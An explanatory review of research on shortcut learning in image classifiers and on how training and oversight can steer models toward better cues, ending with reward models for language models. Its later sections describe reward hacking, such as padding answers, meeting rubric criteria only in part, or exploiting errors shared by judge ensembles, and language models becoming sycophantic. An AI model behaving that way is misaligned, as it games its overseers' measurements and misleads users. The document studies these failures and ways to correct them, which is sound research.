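Selecting a model requires information that the training data doesn't contain. When the training pictures join a zero to a car or a one to a truck, one model might use the digit and another the photograph, and both would classify the training data perfectly. One labelled picture of a zero joined to a truck is enough to choose between them, but the right label depends on whether the task is to recognise digits or vehicles. Alavi cites a more general result, that two causal models can produce exactly the same training data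 and still differ in which cue is stable. Training more models doesn't supply the missing information, though it can show a developer which question to ask.

One version of Alavi's own method uses disagreement in this way. It gathers pictures on which the model has low confidence, or on which two models with different seeds disagree, and looks for what they have in common, such as an unusual background. It then changes the suspected cue in the training pictures but keeps the labels, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. In all nine runs where exact edits were available, this version chose the same edits as one that had access to the model's mistakes.

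The method still needs a check that its edits don't change the correct label. Replacing a waterbird with a landbird also has a large effect on the model's score, but it makes the label wrong. In an experiment on birds with two shortcuts, checking a sample of the edited pictures caught this error, and worst-group accuracy was 98.2%, compared with 85.6% without the check. When the method had to generate its own edits instead of choosing from a ready-made set, accuracy was only 78.9%. Many of the generated edits left the background unchanged.

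### Retraining the last layer

A developer may not need to train a new model if the existing one already encodes the missing cue. The main evidence comes from *Waterbirds*, the dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The two groups where the bird matches the background have 3,498 and 1,057 training pictures, while the two where it doesn't have only 184 and 56.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the type of bird. They tested the networks on new pictures with normal backgrounds and on birds against plain grey.

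| Background matches bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks could recognise the birds about equally well when there was no scenery to mislead them. The networks that did badly on normal backgrounds had encoded the bird but given the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues corrected this as follows:

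1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the internal activity into an answer, and leave the rest unchanged.
3. Collect a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each of the four groups.
4. Train a new last layer on this set, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore irrelevant activity.

On the standard version of Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy on the training mix fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps on most of those pictures. Training the whole network to minimise the worst group's error gave a similar worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, but required group labels for all the training pictures.

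The result partly counters the fragility argument, since a cue can have little effect on a network's output and still be easy to recover. But these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognise birds before being trained on Waterbirds. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on joined pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the other half of the picture 95% or 99% of the time, a new last layer could recover the other half almost as well as a network trained without the digit.

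When the digit always matched, the new layer still did well if the other half was another digit or a simple picture of clothing, but not if it was a harder image, a photograph of a car or truck. So the hardest case from Shah and colleagues remains unsolved. A perfect shortcut also leaves no mismatched pictures in the training data for step 3, so they have to come from elsewhere.

Alavi's experiments show how much pretraining matters. On real bird photographs with two shortcuts, a pretrained network reached 95.7% worst-group accuracy when only its last layer was retrained, and 98.2% when the whole network was. On cats and dogs with four shortcuts, the figures for a network trained from scratch were 19.0% and 71.3%. That network had never properly learned to recognise the animals, so a new last layer had few useful features to draw on.

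Retraining the last layer is less effective when there are several shortcuts, even in a pretrained network. On UrbanCars, with labels for both shortcuts, it only reduced the accuracy loss on pictures with an unusual background and object from 69 points to 45.

### Cues that remain after a correction

A network can also improve on the worst group while still relying on the misleading cue. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports a gain on Waterbirds as large as the one found by Kirichenko and colleagues, but questions whether the network has stopped using the unwanted cues. In a dataset of skin lesions, retraining raised accuracy on the worst group, malignant lesions without a patch in the picture, from 64.4% to 85.8%. It also significantly lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch.

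Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested how long a network keeps using a cue after its removal. They ran a network on a picture and on a copy without the cue, such as the same bird without its background. One layer at a time, they replaced the activity at the cue's location with the activity from the copy. If the cue's influence was still confined to that location, the network should have given the same answer as it did for the copy.

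Overwriting a cue's original location inside the network mostly removed its effect in the early layers. In later layers, overwriting had little effect because the cue had already influenced activity elsewhere. This happened for 86% to 93% of the pictures and cues tested, typically about 60% of the way through the network. The result isn't very surprising, since a network's layers combine information from different parts of a picture, but it means that a correction near the end of the network may come too late to remove everything the cue has changed.

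Wang and Lu also measured how far each corrected network's answers remained from those it would give without the cue, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Retraining the last layer on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 89.8% but left a score of 0.61. Their own method, which chooses an earlier layer for each picture and replaces the activity there, scored 0.14 with a worst-group accuracy of 93.8%. It requires the cue's location in each picture, so it can't help with a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

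## Does training toward human perception make models more robust?

Training a network toward human perception might reduce its reliance even on shortcuts that nobody has noticed, because people's judgements already reflect the cues they consider relevant. Some researchers have tested this by making a network more human-like and measuring what else changes. Others have compared existing models to see whether the more human-like ones are also more robust. These comparisons can cover many models, but the models also differ in size, design and training data, any of which could explain a correlation.

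### Learning from odd ones out

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, developed a method called AligNet that starts from odd-one-out judgements. A person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well with the others. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they focus more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

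An existing dataset, THINGS, has 4.7 million of these judgements, but they cover only 1,854 pictures. Models that the researchers fine-tuned directly on THINGS overfitted, and almost all of them got worse at classifying other pictures. The researchers therefore worked in three steps:

1. They took a large pretrained vision model, left it unchanged, and trained a linear transformation of its output to predict people's judgements. This was the teacher.
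2. They sorted the ImageNet photographs into groups that the teacher treated as similar. They then drew ten million sets of three, with two pictures from one group and one from another, and recorded the teacher's judgement of each set.
3. They fine-tuned other models, the students, to match the teacher's judgements, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The teacher's judgements are probabilities. The teacher gives each pair of pictures a similarity score s, and the probability that a pair is the closest of the three is proportional to e^s. If the scores are 2 for the fox and cat, 1 for the fox and starfish, and 0 for the cat and starfish, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the starfish is the odd one out with a probability of 67%. A student trained on these probabilities learns how close the decision was as well as which picture is most likely the odd one out.

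Step 1 raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and no model could score above about 66.7% because people disagree with each other.

The researchers tested the fine-tuned student models by training simple classifiers on their output. With only one labelled example per category, the student models beat the originals in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten datasets. They also did better on all four BREEDS datasets, where a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong and people find easier, every model improved, by up to 9.5 points.

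Muttenthaler and colleagues report an average gain of 5.6 points on ImageNet-A, but only 1.8 points on corrupted pictures and 1.4 on renditions such as sketches and sculptures. Models from the SigLIP family, which includes the teacher, got slightly worse on the last two. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained almost nothing on tests of this kind and sometimes lost accuracy.

### What the human judgements added

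A student could improve simply because it learns from a stronger model, so the researchers repeated steps 2 and 3 with a teacher that had never learned from people. With this teacher, one student's agreement with people on THINGS rose from 34.9% to 47.5%. With the human-trained teacher, the same student, an image transformer called ViT-B, reached 60.5%.

The human judgements made ViT-B considerably more human-like but added only a little to its one-shot accuracy. Most of the improvement in one-shot accuracy remained with the untrained teacher. The human-trained teacher gave better results in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, but the differences were small. This comparison doesn't cover BREEDS or ImageNet-A, so it is unclear how much of the gains on those datasets came from the human judgements.

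BREEDS also tests something close to what AligNet trains models to do, which is roughly to group poodles with Dalmatians. A network trained only on AligNet did about as well as the pretrained students on two of the BREEDS datasets, but its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was only about 27%, compared with 56% for a pretrained model of the same size. The BREEDS results are therefore good evidence about robustness to new members of a familiar category, but weaker evidence about robustness to other changes, such as a new background.

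AligNet trains a student model on the similarity between whole pictures without specifying which cues to use. The student might learn that a lizard is more like a bird than a leaf, but it could decide this by the legs or the outline. Some evidence suggests that the cues changed anyway. Before fine-tuning, ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background, and afterwards it placed them near other animals.

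The researchers also picked the 200 pairs of pictures on which the AligNet and control versions of ViT-B disagreed most, and asked 49 people how similar the contents were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the AligNet version and −0.12 with the control, which seemed to rely more on style, such as whether a photograph was in colour. Choosing the most extreme disagreements exaggerates the difference between the two versions. Because these tests don't remove cues one at a time, they can't show whether the students use more cues than before or just different ones.

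Human similarity judgements also depend on context, which a fixed set of similarities can't capture. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, using pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. With a picture of a deer as context, people chose the canoe as the odd one out. A model that ignored the deer chose the dog, presumably because the other two pictures contain vehicles. Taking context into account improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15%, and also helped models already fine-tuned with AligNet. The study measured agreement with people, not robustness.

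### Matching the regions people choose

In an earlier study, *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) trained networks more directly on the evidence people use. Their data came from an online game called ClickMe. Players marked the parts of a picture they thought mattered for recognising the object, and a network tried to name the object from those parts alone. The game produced maps of important regions for nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures.

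For networks, the researchers made similar maps by calculating how strongly the output responded to a small change in each pixel. They ranked the pixels in each map by importance and measured the correlation between the rankings, scaled so that 100% meant as much agreement as between two groups of people. The highest score among 84 networks was 38%. The most accurate network, which classified 85.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, scored 22%, no better than a network with 63% accuracy. People's maps generally covered less of the surroundings than the networks' maps did and more of the object, such as an animal's face.

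Fel and colleagues then added the mismatch between the two maps to the training loss:

loss = classification error + λ × map mismatch + penalty on large weights.

They calculated the mismatch at several levels of blur, so that a network got credit for relying on roughly the right part of the image. Networks trained this way became both more human-like and more accurate than ordinary versions of the same designs. Among existing networks, the most accurate had been less human-like than some less accurate ones, so one might have expected human-like training to reduce accuracy.

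But these accuracy gains were measured on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so they don't show that the networks would be more accurate under distribution shift. The maps also only show which parts of an image a network relies on, and don't identify the features it uses there. A network that relies mostly on a dog's face could still classify the image by the texture of the fur.

To match people in this experiment, a network also had to rely less on the background, so it might end up using fewer cues than before. If it then did better in new surroundings, that would support the argument for stable cues rather than the one for redundancy.

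### Learning pictures as well as labels

A network can also become more human-like without any human data beyond the labels. A *discriminative* network learns how probable each label is for a given picture. A *generative* one learns how probable the picture itself is. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained the same network design on a mixture of the two goals:

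objective = (1 − α) × label term + α × picture term.

They rescaled the picture term so both terms had a comparable effect on training, then compared 11 versions with α between 0 and 1. All versions had the same design and data, so differences between them should come from the training goal.

No single value of α was best on all six tests of human-likeness. The best value was always between the extremes, but it ranged from about 0.3 for matching the ClickMe maps to about 0.8 for matching people's uncertainty over ambiguous pictures. On the other four tests, it was mostly between 0.5 and 0.6.

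Networks with a higher α also chose shape over texture more often in cue-conflict tests, with the best mixed versions near 70%. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that local texture is often enough to label a picture, but that judging whether the whole picture is plausible requires its overall shape.

None of the six peaks fell at either extreme, but this is weaker evidence for mixing the two goals than it sounds. Nine of the 11 versions were intermediate, so six peaks placed at random would all have been intermediate about 30% of the time. The purely generative version was also not trained to sort pictures into categories, which put it at a disadvantage on several of the tests. The clustering of most peaks near the middle is stronger evidence for mixing.

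On distorted pictures, mixed versions made errors more like people's than either extreme did, but some much larger generative models made errors that were more human-like still. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that human-likeness doesn't guarantee robustness.

### A comparison of 118 models

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a link between the robustness of 118 existing models and their scores on 106 benchmarks. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a set of four methods for finding tiny changes to a picture that make a model misclassify it. The neural benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, the behavioural ones compare its answers with people's, and the engineering ones measure performance on tasks such as recognising low-contrast pictures.

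Average neural scores explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness (a correlation of about 0.36). Behavioural scores explained 7.1% under the weakest attack and had no statistically significant link with robustness under stronger ones. Engineering scores explained the most, up to 27%.

The averages hid large differences between benchmarks. On many individual behavioural benchmarks, models that behaved more like people tended to be less robust to the stronger attacks. Measures involving texture and shape predicted robustness best. The cue-conflict benchmarks that Hoak and colleagues name count shape choices, although the paper sometimes describes these measures as capturing a preference for texture. The positive correlation means that models that chose shape more often tended to resist attacks better. With so many benchmarks and three strengths of attack, some of the strongest correlations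 may be due to chance, and other factors, such as how a model was trained, could explain others.

Hoak and colleagues also had to leave out seven models whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack would not run on them. Earlier researchers had found this design more robust, but Hoak and colleagues suspect it only made attacks harder to calculate, so weaker tests overestimated its robustness.

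### Images that split two classifiers

A model can also be robust to attacks without being human-like. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four image classifiers that had all gone through adversarial training, which is training on pictures altered to fool them.

The researchers used an image generator to make pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For each picture, they chose two categories, such as a lion and a race car, and searched for an input to the generator that minimised

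−log(probability of "lion" from the first classifier) − log(probability of "race car" from the second).

This total is close to zero only if the two classifiers give different answers, each with almost complete confidence. The search produced 1,008 images. Sixty people took part, and each image was judged by ten of them, who chose between its two categories.

On the images built to expose it, each classifier predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on images where all ten people agreed.

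The design guarantees an average of 50% across the four classifiers, since the two classifiers behind each image always gave opposite answers and every participant had to agree with one of them. Individual classifiers could still score higher or lower. If one had agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other, it would have scored about 86%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. None of the four scored that high. Reznik and colleagues confirmed in simulations that a classifier with human-like categories would have scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

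A search aimed at a particular classifier finds that classifier's peculiarities, and researchers can't easily run the same search against a person. The researchers therefore also tested 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the images:

| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 81.3% |
| One of the 17 models with a person | 67.3% |
| One of the 17 models with another | 67.2% |

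These models agreed with people well above chance, but people agreed with each other much more. The models that resisted attacks best did not agree with people significantly more than the others did, although with only 17 models the test could have missed a modest link.

Adversarial training seems to make models somewhat more human-like. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier experiments on small, simple pictures in which people tended to choose the robust network's answer when it differed from an ordinary network's. But the training directly controls a model's answers only within a small distance of the training pictures, and people still largely agree on what they see in images further away.

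### Failing on the same pictures

We can also compare models with people by looking at which pictures they get wrong. Suppose two observers are each right on 80% of pictures. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so their results will match on 68%. *Error consistency* measures how far the actual match rate exceeds this. If their results match on 84% of pictures, the score is (84 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 0.5.

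In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) applied this measure and a second one, which counts how often two observers give the same wrong answer, to pictures with distortions such as blur, noise and low contrast. They grouped the distortions by how much each reduced people's accuracy, because a setting that barely affects one kind of picture can make another unrecognisable. They left out the most severe group, where people did no better than chance.

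Models trained on both images and text made the most consistently human-like errors, but no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than image transformers under mild distortions, but less human-like errors under severe ones. Under severe blur and noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero, so their human-like errors under mild distortions did not predict their behavior under severe ones.

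Image transformers made the least human-like errors under mild distortions, though they were often at least as accurate as the other models. Models typically did better than people on undistorted or lightly distorted pictures, so copying human errors there would have made them less accurate.

Xu and colleagues suggest that models with human-like errors may use the same features that keep people's accuracy from falling sharply as pictures get worse. That is plausible, but they compared existing models without changing the features a model used. The models with the most human-like errors were also trained differently from the others, so learning from text may have helped them for reasons unrelated to human-likeness.

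### Attacks and natural shifts

Much of the evidence against a close link between robustness and human-likeness concerns adversarial attacks, while AligNet's gains are on natural pictures. Improving one kind of robustness doesn't necessarily improve the other. Chang and colleagues' smoother CLIP models, for example, did better on a newer test set but worse under attack. Muttenthaler and colleagues include a comparison of training methods for ViT-B that makes the same point:

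| Training | ImageNet-A (hard natural photographs) | ImageNet-R (sketches, sculptures and other renditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.3% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial | 8.8% | 50.7% |
| Ordinary, then AligNet | 15.2% | 40.2% |

Adversarial training helped a great deal with renditions but slightly reduced accuracy on the hard photographs in ImageNet-A. The "A" stands for "adversarial" because the dataset's creators selected photographs that models get wrong, without altering any pixels.

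The first two rows come from another group's survey, so the AligNet model may not have started from the same network, which could explain small differences between the rows. This doesn't affect the fall from 11.3% to 8.8%, which suggests that a developer who expects unfamiliar photographs shouldn't rely on a model's resistance to attacks. The AligNet model did better on those photographs but still got about 85% of them wrong.

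## Should oversight reward broad, human-like cue use?

AligNet rewards a model for judging similarity as people do, whatever cues it uses. People who train and check AI systems could reward something more specific, and "broad, human-like cue use" covers several possibilities. They could reward a model for:

1. giving correct answers under varied conditions
2. not relying on a named cue, such as the background
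3. relying on approved cues, such as a bird's shape and plumage
4. keeping its accuracy after losing any one cue

Four invented bird classifiers show how much these rewards differ:

| Cues the classifier relies on | Correct on any background | Ignores background | Uses approved cues | Copes with losing any one cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shape and plumage, either enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
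| A feather pattern too faint for people to see | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Water and reeds, either enough | No | No | No | Yes |

The classifier that uses water and reeds passes only the last test. It still works when one of those cues is missing, but it fails on a duck in a car park, where both are missing.

Researchers have tested training models to answer correctly under varied conditions. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, minimised error on the group where the model did worst. Several research teams have trained networks to avoid a named cue or to use approved ones. Suppression tests measure the fourth ability, but training a model for it is still mostly a proposal.

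The earlier linear example gives some idea of what such training would do. There, ordinary training gave the larger of two perfect cues 99% of the margin. If training instead required a margin of at least 1 from each cue alone, the smallest sufficient weights for cue sizes of 10 and 1 would be 0.1 and 1. Either cue could then disappear without causing an error. If the larger cue reversed, the two would cancel out and the model would perform at chance, whereas the original model got every answer wrong. However, noise in the smaller cue would have about 50 times as much effect relative to the margin as before.

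### Training on reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, started a line of work that trains networks on reasons as well as labels. Someone marks the parts of a training picture that should not matter, and the training loss becomes

label loss + λ × squared gradients in the marked parts + penalty on large weights.

A gradient here measures how much the network's output would change if a pixel changed slightly, so the second term pushes the network to ignore the marked pixels. The number λ sets the weight of that term.

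Ross and colleagues penalised large gradients in the irrelevant parts of the input. They chose not to reward large gradients in the relevant parts, because a network that is sure of its answer should often react little to small changes, even in relevant pixels, and because they could not know in advance how large the gradients should be.

They tested it on tiny coloured pictures that either of two rules could classify perfectly. In one class, the four corners were all the same colour and three pixels in the top row were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The networks consistently learned the corner rule, but learned the top-row rule when the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant. This took about 1,000 marked pictures, or only 50 if every training batch included some of them.

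Over a wide range of settings between these extremes, the networks mixed the two rules. A mild penalty on a dominant cue might therefore make a network use more cues. But the added cue wouldn't necessarily work as a backup, because the network might need both cues at once.

Ross and colleagues also used the penalty to look for cues that nobody had identified in advance. They trained a network, marked whatever it relied on most, and trained another network to avoid that. On the coloured pictures, the first two networks each learned one of the two rules, and the third did no better than chance. Ross and colleagues suggest that the number of accurate networks found this way is a rough measure of redundancy, but this is redundancy in the data, and a single network could still use only one rule.

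One weakness of the method is that a gradient can be small at one picture and large at a slightly different one. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) therefore penalised the largest gradient that could occur as the marked parts varied within a set range. An exact search would take too long, so the paper tried three approximations. The table gives results for the one that calculates an upper limit. Each cell shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy across groups in brackets.

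| Dataset | Ordinary training | 2017 penalty | 2025 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with misleading grey patches | 22.4% (63.9%) | 85.4% (92.2%) | 94.7% (97.0%) |
| Skin lesions | 51.7% (82.0%) | 63.0% (72.5%) | 71.5% (85.4%) |
| Plants | 52.5% (70.8%) | 64.8% (74.5%) | 82.3% (82.7%) |

On skin lesions, the 2017 penalty raised accuracy on the worst group by 11 points but lowered average accuracy by almost 10. Ghitu and colleagues found that networks trained this way had become insensitive to the relevant parts of the picture as well as the parts marked as irrelevant. A network can avoid a penalty for using the wrong cues by responding weakly to everything, so an overseer who uses such a penalty should also check average accuracy.

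Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that penalising wrong reasons doesn't teach a model the right ones. They think it is easier to point to good evidence than to list every mistake, and that a developer who already knows about a shortcut would do better to remove it from the data. In their method, an expert highlights enough of the picture to justify the label. Training then alternates between learning the labels and adjusting one layer so that the network's activity on the whole picture resembles its activity on the highlighted part.

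They trained networks on drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads, then tested them on plain triangles and circles to see whether the networks had learned the intended rule. With 100 training drawings, networks trained on labels alone scored 62.3%, those with the 2017 penalty 60.6%, and those with the new method 81.3%. With 1,000 drawings, the scores were 84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6%. The new method's advantage disappeared when one class made up 90% of the 1,000 drawings.

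The 2017 penalty probably did better in the tests by Ghitu and colleagues because their pictures contained a shortcut that someone could mark. The main problem with the drawings was too little data.

Rewarding a model for using approved cues doesn't necessarily make it use more of them, either. In another of Tao and Shokri's tasks, the networks had to separate two species of blue bird that differ only in beak size, and the experts highlighted only the beak. A network that learned to use only the highlighted cue would have nothing else to go on if a leaf covered the beak.

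### Penalising reliance on a concept

Marking part of a picture works only for cues that have a location. At the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, developed a penalty that can also cover cues such as agreement with the user. It works as follows:

1. Collect examples with and without the concept, such as the same birds over water and over land.
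2. Record the network's internal activity at one layer and subtract the average for one set from the average for the other. The result is a direction that represents the concept.
3. Measure the *attribution*, which is how much the output depends on the activity along this direction.
4. Train the network to minimise

loss = task loss + λ × mean squared attribution.

Suppose a network's output is 2 × shape + 4 × background. In the simplest version of the method, the attribution to the background is 4, which adds 16λ to the loss. Halving the weight on the background cuts this penalty to 4λ. The network can still encode the background, as long as its answer doesn't depend on the background.

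Fel and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in all 2,066 training pictures, so a network could predict every training label from the background alone. DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with penalties at the final layer. The information missing from the labels came from 64 birds that the researchers showed on both backgrounds. They didn't need to label the species of these birds, but they had to know that the background was the problem.

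They also trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. In the training data, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain, and nobody else did. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Penalising reliance on the drain closed most of this gap.

In another version, a language model reviewed what the network's internal features responded to and selected those that seemed irrelevant to the disease. These included features for drains, electrode leads, printed text and image borders. Some of the penalties based on these features worked as well as or better than training on balanced data. This partly answers the objection that someone has to name the shortcut first. But the method still used 600 X-rays that included patients with a collapsed lung and no drain. Each of the four test groups had only 25 patients, and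 the 56% accuracy in the worst group is little better than chance.

The third test measured *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researchers asked language models factual questions, told them they were incorrect, and counted how often they changed their answers. One stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies made the models more sycophantic, although a language model that checked the replies classified fewer than 1% as sycophantic. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly.

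Penalising reliance on the sycophancy direction kept a 7-billion-parameter model's sycophancy close to its earlier level and preserved most of the other benefits of the training. The penalty also worked on 13-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models. However, only one attribution method worked well, and others that had succeeded on Waterbirds failed here.

These penalties forbid certain cues but don't reward using many, so a bird classifier that stops using the background might rely on the bill alone. Fel and colleagues came closer to specifying a backup cue when they trained a classifier on photographs of dogs to rely on the tongue if it was visible and otherwise on the ears. When they masked parts of the pictures, the classifier followed this rule. But someone had to choose both cues and the order in which to use them.

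### What reward models rely on

No simple formula defines a good answer to most questions people ask a language model. Developers therefore often show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The language model then learns to write answers that get high scores. If 100 extra words raise the score as much as being correct does, the model can score well by padding its answers. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A bird classifier undergoes a distribution shift when someone uses it in a new place, but training against a reward model creates a shift by searching for answers that score well. Relying on a poor cue is therefore riskier for a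 reward model than for a bird classifier.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested reward models on 69 distribution shifts. One model trained on programming instructions chose the better answer to 84% of questions about US history. But the models often failed when the prompt offered a reward, such as $100, for breaking the instruction. They tended to give higher scores to text to which a language model assigns high probability. This cue worked well across many large shifts, but it favoured what a person on the internet might write over text that followed the instruction. The researchers also cite evidence that models trained on people's preferences often ranked longer incorrect answers above shorter correct ones.

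One response is to restrict what the reward model can use. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split a model's internal activity into two parts and calculated the score from only one. Training pushes the scored part to keep just enough information to predict people's preferences and strips such information from the other part. This is close to requiring a minimal sufficient subset.

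In one test, they added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, then to 30% of both kinds in the test data. Compared with results without the added openings, a standard reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points to 59.2%, while their model's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points to 70.6%. Their model's scores for maths answers also varied much less with length than those of the other reward models, which gave longer answers lower scores. Length bias therefore doesn't always favour long answers.

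The researchers then used each reward model to train a language model and tested it on new sets of maths problems:

| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on new problem sets |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Standard | 83.1% |
| Restricted, without the two-part split | 49.9% |
| Restricted, with the two-part split | 89.6% |

Restricting a reward model's information can therefore produce either the best or the worst result. Yang and colleagues call the part they keep "causal", but their training objective cannot directly distinguish causes of good answers from cues that merely predict people's choices. The method's results under changed conditions are therefore better evidence for it than its name.

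Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, took a broader approach. A language model listed the qualities that should matter for each question, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrote answers to make one quality better or worse. The reward model learned to prefer the better version, so it had to respond to each quality separately. The researchers also matched pairs of answers with unrelated questions and trained the reward model to score both answers equally, because neither addressed the question.

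On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, this raised one model's accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8%. It also made the models more robust to changes that preserved the text's meaning, such as paraphrasing. This is probably the best evidence here for rewarding several approved cues, but it isn't evidence for backups, because a good answer needs both accuracy and relevance, whereas water and reeds are two signs of the same answer. A reward model shouldn't keep giving an answer a high score after it has become false.

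### Rubrics that leave something out

A developer can also list the approved cues in a *rubric*, where each criterion has a weight. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model this way on medical and science questions and checked the grading with a panel of three stronger models.

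With a weak grader, many apparent improvements were false. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion.

Better grading could not make up for criteria missing from the rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarises results in which judges with a rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without one preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less concise and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer could meet by including something.

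Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for mentioning particular facts and one for making no false statements. An answer that mentions all nine facts but adds a dangerous error scores 90%, while a shorter answer with six of the facts and no errors scores 70%. Scoring answers against a long list of approved cues can therefore favor the wrong one.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested removing a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. All answers to the same question were scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores were comparable. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and performance on the full rubric stayed close to that of ordinary training. This made the rubric harder to exploit, and it is the closest of these experiments to rewarding a model for not depending on any one item. But the method removes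 criteria from the reward rather than cues from the model's input, and it can't add a criterion that the rubric lacked.

### Judges with the same weakness

Another way to add breadth is to combine several reward models into an *ensemble*. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking. They worked better when the models started pretraining from different random points than when only their later training differed. Some reward hacking remained because all the models made similar errors.

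Adding judges doesn't remove an error they share, and the same is true of cues that fail together. Suppose a short answer deserves 6 points and a long one deserves 5, but every judge adds 2 points for length. Averaging a hundred judges may cancel their individual errors, but the long answer still wins 7 to 6. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes this from a harmless shared error, such as adding 2 points to every answer to a question, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The paper also notes that disagreement between judges can reveal their individual errors but not the ones they share.

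*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that a language model trained on an ensemble's scores became more accurate at maths problems at first. With further training, its accuracy fell while the scores kept rising, as had happened with a single judge.

### Stated reasons and actual reasons

Rewarding a model for explanations that sound right to people does not ensure that it relies on the cues people use, because it can learn which reasons people like without using them. A hate-speech classifier could highlight an insult while basing its decision on the name of an ethnic group in the same post. Rewarding the highlight would make the explanation more convincing without changing the decision.

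Researchers call an explanation *plausible* if it matches the reasons people would give, and *faithful* if it describes how the model reached its answer. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, trained a hate-speech classifier on posts in which people had marked the words that justified their labels. One part of the network learned to predict the marked words, and another chose the label. Both parts used the same underlying activity, so learning to predict the marked words could affect the choice of label, but nothing forced the second part to use the words the first part predicted.

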